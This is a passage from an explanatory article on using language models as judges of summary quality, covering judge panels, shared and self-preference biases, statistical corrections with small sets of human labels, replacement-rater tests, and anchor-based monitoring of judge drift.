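The evidence on panels is mixed. *SynthAVE*'s panel outperformed each of its members. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, also got better results from a panel than from a single model. But in Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best judge on 71.8%, a negligible difference. On a second set of sentence pairs, the panel did worse than the best judge, scoring 77.7% to the judge's 84.2%.

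A majority vote helps most when the judges are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. It can reduce accuracy when several weaker judges share a mistake and outvote a better one. A panel is therefore a sensible choice for a researcher who doesn't know which judge is best. Finding the best one requires correct labels, which usually come from people.

More complicated ways of combining the votes didn't solve the problem. One standard method estimates each judge's accuracy from how the judges agree with one another, without any correct labels. It assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the correct label. In Kohli's main test it scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

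Shared errors also make it risky to test one model against another's verdicts, because a judge would be marked correct whenever it made the same mistake as the model that supplied the labels. Kohli avoided a newer version of one benchmark because some of its factuality labels came from agreement between GPT-4o and Claude. In Kohli's own panel, the errors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were correlated at 0.59.

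### Familiar text and related models

Judges may also favor the same kinds of writing. Stureborg and colleagues tested this on SummEval using perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 6 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as hard as choosing among six equally likely words. They calculated each summary's perplexity with GPT-3, then averaged it across the summaries that received each score from GPT-4 and, separately, from the human experts.

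| Quality | GPT-4, score of 2 | GPT-4, score of 5 | Experts, score of 2 | Experts, score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

The experts also tended to give higher scores to more predictable summaries, which is reasonable because clumsy sentences are harder to predict. But the difference was larger for GPT-4 on every quality. For coherence, it was 2.81 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for the experts.

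GPT-4's scores varied with the perplexity of the source article (lower perplexity means more predictable text). Summaries that it gave a 5 for coherence came from articles with an average perplexity of 6.51, while those it gave a 2 came from articles with an average of 8.32. For the experts' scores, the two averages were almost the same (7.63 and 7.67). These are correlations from one judge released in 2023, so they don't prove that predictability itself raised the scores or that current judges show the same pattern.

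More recently, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* found that language models judging search results significantly favoured ranking systems that were themselves based on language models. Rankers and judges both estimate how relevant a document is, so they can make the same mistake. A summarisation system that writes several drafts and uses a language model to pick one might gain a similar advantage.

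The same study found no evidence of bias when judges assessed AI-generated text, although that experiment was preliminary. A judge may therefore favour a related system without favouring all machine-written text. The study also describes a system that other researchers built to do well with a publicly known judge. It ranked fifth under that judge but 28th under human assessors.

A judge's small preference for one system can reverse a ranking of summarisers. Suppose system P's summaries deserve an average of 4.0 and system Q's deserve 4.1, but the judge adds 0.3 points to P's because P is based on a model related to the judge. P then scores 4.3 and ranks above Q, however many articles the judge scores. A second judge with the same preference would appear to confirm the result. Human ratings of some summaries from both systems would show that the judge's scores are 0.3 points too high for P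 and about right for Q.

### What if the judge doesn't know the answer?

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) studied another source of shared errors. They had people label 1,200 language model answers as correct or incorrect, including answers to a new set of difficult finance questions. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper, judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A judge can therefore agree well with people overall and still be unreliable on the hardest questions.

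Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person greatly improved its agreement with the human labels and reduced its preference for its own answers. In one comparison, the quality of the reference mattered more than the strength of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people better with good references than GPT-4o did with references written by a model. A model-written reference can contain the same mistake as the answer, and the judge may then accept both.

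Summaries are different because the source document already contains the facts needed to check them. Adding a reference summary can make a judge flag harmless differences, as Kumar and colleagues found with news articles. But the source may not be enough if the judge can't understand it. A judge that misreads a drug dose or a legal term might accept a summary that makes the same mistake, and a second model might accept it too.

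### Which summaries are hard to judge?

If judges struggled with the same summaries as people, a researcher could use their uncertainty to decide which cases need more attention. Cong and colleagues tested this with their 17 open-weight judges and the human ratings in SummEval. Their statistical model of the ratings also predicts each individual rating. Cong and colleagues then measured how far the actual ratings were from the predicted ones:

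hardness = average of |actual rating − predicted rating|

They calculated this separately for people and for judges. Across 6,400 combinations of summary and quality, the two sets of values correlated at only 0.145. The correlation fell to 0.09 when they used only the larger models and the three experts, whose estimates of overall quality agreed much better.

The researchers called a combination "hard" if its value was above the median for that group of raters.

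| Quality | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

Consistency was the hardest quality for the judges to rate, perhaps because it requires checking details against the source. For coherence, the judges' ratings fitted the model much better than the human ratings did. This better fit doesn't show that the judges were more accurate, because they could all be wrong in the same predictable way.

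A high value doesn't always indicate difficulty either. The model gives each summary a single overall quality, so the sentence about the captured whale might have a predicted rating of about 3. Raters who correctly gave it a 5 for fluency and a 1 for consistency would all be far from that prediction, even if they agreed completely.

Cong and colleagues also tried to use simple features of the texts to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for judges. These cases made up 23.3% of the total. The predictions scored 0.631 overall and 0.717 for relevance alone, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For consistency, useful features included the number of digits, the number of negations and the length of the source. A researcher could use such features to send more summaries full of numbers to human raters, but the predictions are too weak to identify all the cases that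 need checking.

### Does agreement carry over to another field?

*A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo as a judge of summaries of patients' questions, medical answers and conversations with doctors. For each of 246 pairs of summaries, one by Llama 2 and one by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better summary or a tie. Four medical experts did the same.

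The researchers left out one expert at a time and used the majority verdict of the other three as the standard. On average, the left-out expert matched this standard 45.10% of the time and GPT-4 matched it 46.95%. By this measure, GPT-4 performed as well as an expert.

However, the experts agreed so little that the human level is a low standard. All four agreed on only 19.2% of the pairs, and their average kappa was between 0.04 and 0.24, depending on the dataset. Picking one of the three answers at random would match a given verdict a third of the time. A judge can reach the human level on such a task and still be a poor guide to which summary is better.

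GPT-4 agreed with at least one expert on 83.06% of the pairs, the study's most favourable figure. Agreement is easier to reach on this measure because, when experts disagree, more of the possible answers match at least one of them. Judging by how often the experts agreed, a random choice would have matched at least one expert roughly 60% to 76% of the time.

Two people without medical training also compared the summaries in three of the five datasets and agreed on a joint verdict for each pair. GPT-4 matched their verdicts 64.32% of the time and the experts' majority verdict 50.67% of the time. The samples were small, so the true difference is uncertain. But when GPT-4 and the lay readers both disagreed with the experts, they often preferred a summary for its fluency or superficial detail, while the experts put clinical accuracy first. A judge checked only against lay readers could look suitable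 for medical work when it isn't.

Specialist training didn't solve this problem. OpenBioLLM, a model trained on medical texts, matched the experts' majority only 38.32% of the time, the lowest rate among the four language models tested as judges.

Results can differ even within one field. *BriefMe*'s judge received high marks for its ratings of legal argument summaries. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a language model's grades on a qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeals body differed substantially from those of the human examiners. The tasks, languages and judges were all different, so it is unclear which of these caused the difference in results. Researchers need to check a judge again when they move to a new field or to a new task in the same field.

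### Which tests need human ratings?

Some useful tests need no new human ratings. Researchers can check whether a judge's verdict changes when they run the same prompt again, reword it or swap the order of two summaries. A judge that often changes its verdict is unsuitable for decisions about single summaries. A judge that passes these tests is consistent, but it may still make the same mistake every time.

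Researchers can test a judge's validity directly by planting errors in summaries. They change a fact so that it contradicts the source, such as the date of the Apollo landing, and check whether the judge flags it. To test for false alarms, they can use sentences that keep the source's meaning exactly. In both cases, they already know the correct answer, so they don't need human raters.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, which is the weakness of this method. In FINAL, for example, GPT-4o missed details that were true but unsupported. When annotators replaced those details with false ones, it caught most of them. A test using only the false replacements would have made GPT-4o look much better than it was.

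Judges can also help when two human studies contradict each other. Huidrom and Belz proposed using them to help decide which study to check for mistakes. This requires no new human ratings, but it still depends on existing ones.

Other questions do need human ratings, or at least a person's careful check of the source:

- How many of the errors that occur in real summaries does the judge miss?
- Do its scores for relevance or coherence reflect what the intended readers want?
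- Which of two judges is more accurate on this task?
- Does the judge favour one of the systems it is comparing?
- Is a score of 4 good enough for publication?

Human ratings are most needed when a wrong verdict could do serious harm. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), which covers language models in finance, recommends calibrating judges against human-rated examples for high-risk uses and having experts check them periodically. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Microsoft has used language models to label search results for Bing since late 2022 and regularly compares their labels with those of trained human assessors.

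Human ratings are still expensive. Statistical corrections can reduce the number needed, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that they can't reduce it by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

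## How can a small set of human ratings correct and monitor a judge?

If people have rated a few hundred summaries, a researcher can measure the judge's errors on those and correct its results on the rest. The researcher can also have the judge score the same summaries again periodically to check whether it has changed. Most of these methods correct a percentage or an average, so they don't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

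### Correcting a yes/no judge

Suppose a judge flags 20% of a system's summaries as inconsistent with their sources. On summaries that people have labeled, it catches 70% of the bad ones and clears 90% of the good ones. (GPT-5's figures in Ding and colleagues' test were similar.) Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the true share of bad summaries with a formula from medical screening:

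true share = (flagged + cleared − 1) / (caught + cleared − 1)

In this example, that is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.60, or 16.7%. Counting gives the same answer. If 100 of 600 summaries are bad, the judge flags 70 of those and 50 of the 500 good ones, for a total of 120, or 20% of all the summaries.

The uncorrected figure can also be too low. This judge's false alarms and missed errors cancel out when 25% of the summaries are bad. If half of them were bad, it would flag only 40% of all the summaries.

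Suppose a new version of the judge catches 80% of the bad summaries and clears 85% of the good ones. It flags about 26% of the same summaries, which makes the system look worse, but the formula still gives 16.7% with the new version's error rates. The researchers can measure those rates without new human labels by running the new version on the summaries that people have already labeled.

The corrected share is uncertain because both the flagged share and the judge's error rates come from samples. Lee and colleagues' formula for its variance includes both sources:

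variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/g + t² × d(1 − d)/b] / (c + d − 1)²

Here p is the share that the judge flagged among n summaries, and t is the corrected share. The judge did not flag a share c of the g summaries labeled good, and it flagged a share d of the b summaries labeled bad. With 1,000 judged summaries, 100 labeled good and 100 labeled bad, the standard error in the example is 4.8 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%.

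Most of that uncertainty comes from the good summaries. They are five times as common as the bad ones, so a small error in estimating the false alarm rate has a large effect. Labeling 140 good and 60 bad summaries instead would lower the standard error to 4.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten of each first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

A test of the method used chatbot replies, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and human votes as the standard. The correction brought the average error in each of six chatbots' win rates close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

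### Is the correction better than using the human labels alone?

A researcher with human labels for 200 summaries could ignore the judge and report the share that people called bad. If the 200 are a random sample and 16.7% are bad, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. Using the same labels to measure the judge's errors and then applying the formula above gives a less precise estimate in this example, with a standard error of at least 3.9 points however many summaries the judge rates.

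Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be to help. If 16.7% of summaries are bad, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad summaries must be right about 90% of the time. A judge that is right less than about 85% of the time doesn't help, whatever the share of bad summaries. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons seem to have been easier.

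The correction is more useful when the same labels are reused many times. It still works if the share of bad summaries changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A company could therefore label 200 summaries once and use them to correct the judge's results every month. Without a judge, it would need new labels each time.

Using one set of labels for several summarisation systems is riskier than labelling each system's summaries separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers justify sharing labels and report the judge's error rates. Suppose 16.7% of the summaries from both system P and system Q are bad, but P's errors are more obvious. The judge catches 80% of P's bad summaries and 60% of Q's, and wrongly flags 10% of the good summaries from each. It therefore flags 21.7% of P's summaries and 18.3% of Q's. If the researcher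 corrects both figures using the average catch rate of 70%, they become 19.4% and 13.9%, which widens the gap even though the two systems are equally good.

### Correcting an average score

For scores from 1 to 5, a researcher can use prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge scores a large set of summaries, and people also rate a small random sample from the same source. The corrected average is:

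corrected average = judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose the judge gives 10,000 summaries an average score of 4.10. On 200 other summaries, rated by both people and the judge, the human scores are on average 0.30 lower than the judge's. The corrected average for the 10,000 is 4.10 − 0.30 = 3.80.

The two averages come from separate summaries, so their variances add up:

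standard error = √(s² / N + v² / n)

N is the number of summaries that only the judge scored, and s is the standard deviation of its scores. For the n human-rated summaries, v is the standard deviation of the difference between the human and judge scores. If N is 10,000, n is 200, s is 0.8 and v is 0.6, the standard error is √(0.64/10,000 + 0.36/200) = 0.043, so the 95% interval runs from about 3.72 to 3.88.

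The benefit depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. In the table, the human scores have an assumed standard deviation of 1, and the rest of the example is unchanged.

| Correlation between judge and human scores | Standard error | Human ratings needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.043 | 536 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | 235 |
| 0.3 | 0.077 | 171 |
| No judge | 0.071 | 200 |

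With a correlation of 0.3, the correction does worse than the 200 human ratings alone, because the judge's scores add more noise than they remove. The researcher can avoid this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight below 1 in both parts of the formula. With the best weight and a very large N, the share of human ratings saved equals the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.5, close to G-Eval's Spearman correlation on SummEval, would save about a quarter of the human ratings.

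The same method works for yes/no labels if bad summaries count as 1 and good ones as 0. For the judge that catches 70% of bad summaries and clears 90% of good ones, the best weight would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 31%. The method is therefore a better choice than the first formula when the labeled summaries are a fresh random sample.

This method can be badly wrong when the labeled summaries aren't a random sample of the ones being judged. Suppose a researcher deliberately picks 100 bad and 100 good summaries to label. The judge flags 40% of them as bad instead of 50%, so the method adds 10 percentage points to every result. For the system with 20% of its summaries flagged, it estimates that 30% are bad, while the true share is 16.7%. The first formula still gives the correct answer because it uses the judge's error rates on bad and good summaries separately. Lee and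 colleagues confirmed this difference in simulations where the labeled set and the new data had different shares of correct answers.

### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, regardless of the correction method or the number of judge verdicts. This limit applies to estimates of how often a model is right, so it covers factual consistency better than qualities such as relevance, for which there may be no correct answer.

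Suppose 90% of a system's summaries are consistent and the judge's labels are right 90% of the time. At best, in every hundred summaries, the judge catches all ten bad ones and wrongly flags ten good ones, so half of its flags are wrong. The squared correlation between its labels and the correct ones is then 0.44, so the judge saves at most 44% of the human labels. As errors in the summaries become rarer and the judge's accuracy rises to match, this maximum saving approaches 50% but never reaches it.

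The condition is easy to meet when the summaries are good. If 97% of a system's summaries are consistent, the limit applies even to a judge that labels 95% of summaries correctly. A judge that is more accurate than the system can in principle save more than half of the human ratings, but it may not. In the first example, the judge labels 86.7% of summaries correctly and 83.3% of the system's summaries are good, yet the judge saves only 31% of the ratings.

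### Can the judge replace a human rater?

Some researchers want to use a judge as one more rater, without correcting its scores. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether this is justified. It needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 texts.

1. The researcher leaves out one rater.
2. For each text, the researcher checks whether the judge's score or the left-out rater's score is closer to the remaining raters' scores. A tie counts for both.
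3. The researcher calculates how often the judge did at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the judge.
4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, which reflects the judge's lower cost. The allowance is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every rater, with an adjustment for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

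For example, suppose three experts give a summary 3, 4 and 5, and the judge gives it a 4. The judge's score is closer to the 4 and 5 than the first expert's 3 is, and closer to the 3 and 4 than the third expert's 5 is. The judge ties with the second expert, who also gave a 4.

None of the six models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, passed on SummEval when the prompt contained no examples. With four human-scored summaries in the prompt, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on average in samples of 100 ratings. Calderon and colleagues think the examples brought the models' use of the scale closer to the experts'.

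The results also depended on which quality was rated, with most models passing for coherence and relevance but failing for consistency and fluency. The experts scored most summaries close to 5 for consistency and fluency, so they probably matched one another more closely than a judge that used more of the scale could match them. They agreed least on relevance, which made it easier for a judge to pass. Passing shows only that the judge is about as good as another rater from the same group.

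A judge can also do well on the test's main measure by giving the most common score. Across all four qualities, Mistral 7B had the lowest correlation with the experts (0.12), but it matched or beat the left-out expert on 62% of ratings, more than any other model. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven spread of scores.

Their test requires the same people to rate every text, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws many random samples of texts with three human ratings each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if alpha falls by clearly less than a tenth of the disagreement among the human raters.

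On SummEval, the human raters' alpha in this test was 0.60, so the disagreement was 0.40 and the largest acceptable drop was 0.04. Replacing a human rating with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65. Using GPT-5.6 Terra instead lowered it to 0.54, and using the small Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.28.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations when they reasoned step by step, and in 95 when the researchers counted each judge's best prompt. The second figure somewhat overstates how well judges would do in practice, because a researcher wouldn't know in advance which prompt was best.

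One dataset of images had known correct labels, so the researchers could check the test against them. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But no test of this kind can detect an error that the judge and the raters share.

### Showing the judge errors that people have marked

Human labels can also improve the verdicts themselves. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) developed FaithJudge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. It gives the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. For the Apollo article, the prompt might include an earlier summary that gives both men's ages as 39, with a note that the source gives Armstrong's as 38. The judge is then more likely to check the ages in the new summary.

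The researchers tested FaithJudge on FaithBench, the dataset of hard cases with ten summaries of each article. The judge labeled one summary at a time and saw the other nine with their human annotations. The researchers scored only summaries that people had called clearly consistent or clearly wrong. The table compares FaithJudge's balanced accuracy with the best that each model reached without the annotations.

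| Judge | Best prompt without annotations | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9% | 60.8% |

All but the small Llama model improved by 9 to 15 points. With the annotations, o3-mini correctly identified 81% of the bad summaries and 87% of the good ones. Adding more annotated summaries helped it catch more errors but slightly increased false alarms. A majority vote of o3-mini and three other models was less accurate than o3-mini alone.

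The judge may have improved partly by learning the annotators' habits. The labels on the nine examples and on the tenth summary came from the same project, so a judge that copied a questionable standard from the examples would score better. Tamber and colleagues found some incorrect labels in FaithBench.

FaithJudge can only judge summaries of articles that already have several annotated summaries, so it suits a leaderboard where each new model summarises the same articles. Of the 45 possible pairs among ten models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the human labels. HHEM, a small program built to detect hallucinations, reversed 16.

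### Did the summaries get worse, or did the judge change?

When a judge's scores fall, the summaries may have got worse or the judge may have changed. Li distinguishes the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of texts with stored human ratings. Changes to the summarisation system don't affect these texts, so if the judge's scores for them move, the judge must have changed.

Li tested the method on chatbot replies and on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit post summaries that people rated for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality. A cheap judge scored every new summary, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about 30% of them. One part of the monitor raised an alarm if these scores fell clearly below their earlier level. After every five new summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored one randomly chosen anchor from a set of 200.

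The second part of the monitor collects evidence from the anchors. With all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1, it calculates a gap for each anchor:

gap = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means that judge and human agree. The monitor already knows the average gap from before monitoring began. It starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by this factor:

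factor = 1 + bet × (earlier average gap − current gap)

This version tests for a stricter judge, and a version with the sign reversed tests for a more lenient one. The bet is a number that the monitor sets using only earlier anchors.

Suppose the average gap was 0.52, and the judge then becomes stricter by 0.2 points, which lowers the gap to 0.42. With a bet of 1, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1.1. The alarm threshold for TL;DR is 80, so the monitor would need 46 anchors to reach it. The system would produce about 230 new summaries in that time.

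If the judge hasn't changed, the factor averages 1, and the chance that the evidence ever reaches 80 is at most 1 in 80. The monitor tracks eight such values, one in each direction for each of the four qualities, so the chance of any false alarm from the anchors is at most 10%, however long the monitor runs.

A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new summaries, so the system alarm may come before the anchor alarm. The monitor therefore waits before attributing the change to the system. In the main experiments, it attributed the change to the judge if the anchor alarm came before the system alarm or within 300 summaries after it, and to the system otherwise.

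The table shows the results on TL;DR. Each run had 1,200 summaries, and any change came after the first 300.

| What changed | Runs | Blamed the judge | Blamed the system | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's prompt became stricter | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Stricter prompt and worse summaries | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Worse summaries only | 60 | 2 | 56 | 2 |
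| Nothing | 60 | 2 | 0 | 58 |

The monitor attributed every prompt change correctly. (The paper's text reports 240 out of 240, but its table lists the 120 runs shown here.) In half of those runs, the summaries had also become worse, but the monitor attributed the alarm only to the judge. Li designed it this way because scores from a changed judge can't show whether the system is worse. After such an alarm, the researcher still has to check the system, for example by measuring the new judge's errors on the anchors and correcting its results.

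The change of model was harder to detect because it raised scores only slightly. When the monitor did detect it, detection typically took 555 summaries. The zero in the "blamed the system" column is also less impressive in that row, because the system alarm responds only to falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones.

With too few anchors, the monitor can identify the wrong cause of a drop in scores. In another test, Li lowered the judge's scores by about 0.25 and shortened the wait to 50 summaries. With 200 anchors and one check after every five summaries, the monitor wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 5 of 60 runs. That rose to 58 of 60 with 50 anchors and one check after every 20 summaries, because the anchors' correct signal came too late.

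### Why not use a standard test?

A common alternative is to use a standard statistical test at the 5% level after every new anchor to compare the judge's recent gaps with its earlier ones. In Li's experiments, when nothing had changed, this approach raised a false alarm in 75% of runs with chatbot replies and 67% of runs with TL;DR summaries. The anchor method raised one in 3% of runs on both.

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. Twenty independent tests would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests on overlapping sets of anchors aren't independent, so the risk grows more slowly. A researcher using a standard test should decide in advance when to run it, such as once after 200 anchors, and not stop early because a result looks interesting.

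### Checking a new judge before using it

A researcher who plans to change the judge need not wait for an alarm. Zhang and Yang propose first testing the new version on anchors with about 200 calls, enough for the old and new judges to each score 48 texts twice. The anchors should include some texts known to be sound and some known to be flawed. The researcher asks three questions, in this order.

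| Question | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores still distinguish the texts? | More than half of the texts get the same score, or sound and flawed texts differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | The old and new judges agree less with each other (by Kendall's tau) than either does with itself | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
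| Have the scores moved up or down? | More than 10% of the texts move across the pass mark | Convert the old scores using the anchors |

Zhang and Yang set the limits partly after seeing some of their data, so the check needs testing on new cases. They applied it unchanged to two later pairs of models. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the check correctly identified the kind of problem and recommended converting the scores, but only 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% of the larger collection.

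Some of the warning signs are also unstable with so few texts. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the anchors, the 0.30 limit identified Mistral's collapsed scores in only 51% of samples. The share of identical scores was a much clearer sign. Zhang and Yang suggest using at least 24 anchors and running a larger test whenever a result is close to a limit.

All of this evidence comes from research proposals. A researcher could use the same procedure for summaries, with 24 or more rated by humans, but should choose the limits again. For instance, a judge of factual consistency will normally give most good summaries the same top score, so the first warning sign could appear even when nothing is wrong.

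### What makes these methods fail?

#### Unrepresentative anchors

The anchors have to resemble the summaries the judge will rate. Suppose the judge catches 90% of summaries with planted mistakes but only 70% of those with natural mistakes. If a researcher measures the judge's errors on the planted mistakes, the correction for the system in the first example gives (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 12.5%, although 16.7% of that system's summaries are bad.

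Conversions between judges have the same weakness. Zhang and Yang used 24 anchors to fit a straight line from Gemma 3's scores to Gemma 4's. Gemma 3's scores for the anchors spanned only two points, too narrow a range to show how the two scales were related. On other proposals, the conversion moved Gemma 3's average score much further from Gemma 4's. Random samples of proposals worked better for Qwen, but even 80 were usually too few for Gemma.

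A random sample of recent summaries is the safest choice. If it contains too few bad summaries, the researcher can add more from the same systems, as long as the correction treats bad and good summaries separately. A company that starts to summarise a new kind of document also needs to add summaries of that kind. Li's monitor combines the evidence from all anchors, so it may be slow to detect a change in the judge that affects only one topic.

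#### Faulty human labels

The correction formulas treat the human labels as correct, so errors that the raters missed distort the result. Suppose 10% of the summaries people labeled "good" are actually bad. The judge flags 70% of these bad summaries and 10% of the truly good ones, which is 16% of all the summaries labeled "good". It therefore seems to clear only 84% of good summaries instead of 90%, and the corrected share for the first example falls from 16.7% to (0.20 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.84 − 1) = 7.4%.

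The corrected figure of 7.4% estimates the share that the same raters would have found if they had checked every summary. The correction can make a judge's results match the raters', but it can't make them more accurate than the raters'. More labels from the same people would narrow the interval around 7.4% without moving it closer to the truth. It would be better to spend some of the budget on rechecking the human-rated summaries against their sources.

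Constant errors in the labels do less harm when the researcher only wants to know whether the judge has changed. Li's monitor compares today's gap with the earlier gap, so a rater who was always half a point too strict affects both equally. But if the company changes its standard, for example by starting to count omissions as errors, the stored ratings go out of date. Li recommends having people re-rate the anchors from time to time.

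#### Anchors in the training data

A judge may have learned the anchors' human ratings during training. Calderon and colleagues warn that this may have happened with SummEval, which is public and widely used. A judge that has memorized every anchor label appears to make no errors, so the first formula leaves its results unchanged. If that judge actually catches 70% of bad summaries and clears 90% of good ones, and it labels 20% of the new summaries bad, the 20% estimate would go uncorrected.

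A monitor might not reveal the problem. It might raise an alarm because the judge's scores had moved closer to the human ones, but a better judge would also trigger that alarm.

Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping the human ratings private and using source documents written after the judge's training ended. They can also have people rate a few dozen new summaries whenever they adopt a new judge. If the judge agrees with people much better on the old anchors than on new summaries of similar difficulty, it may have memorised the anchors, and researchers should replace them.
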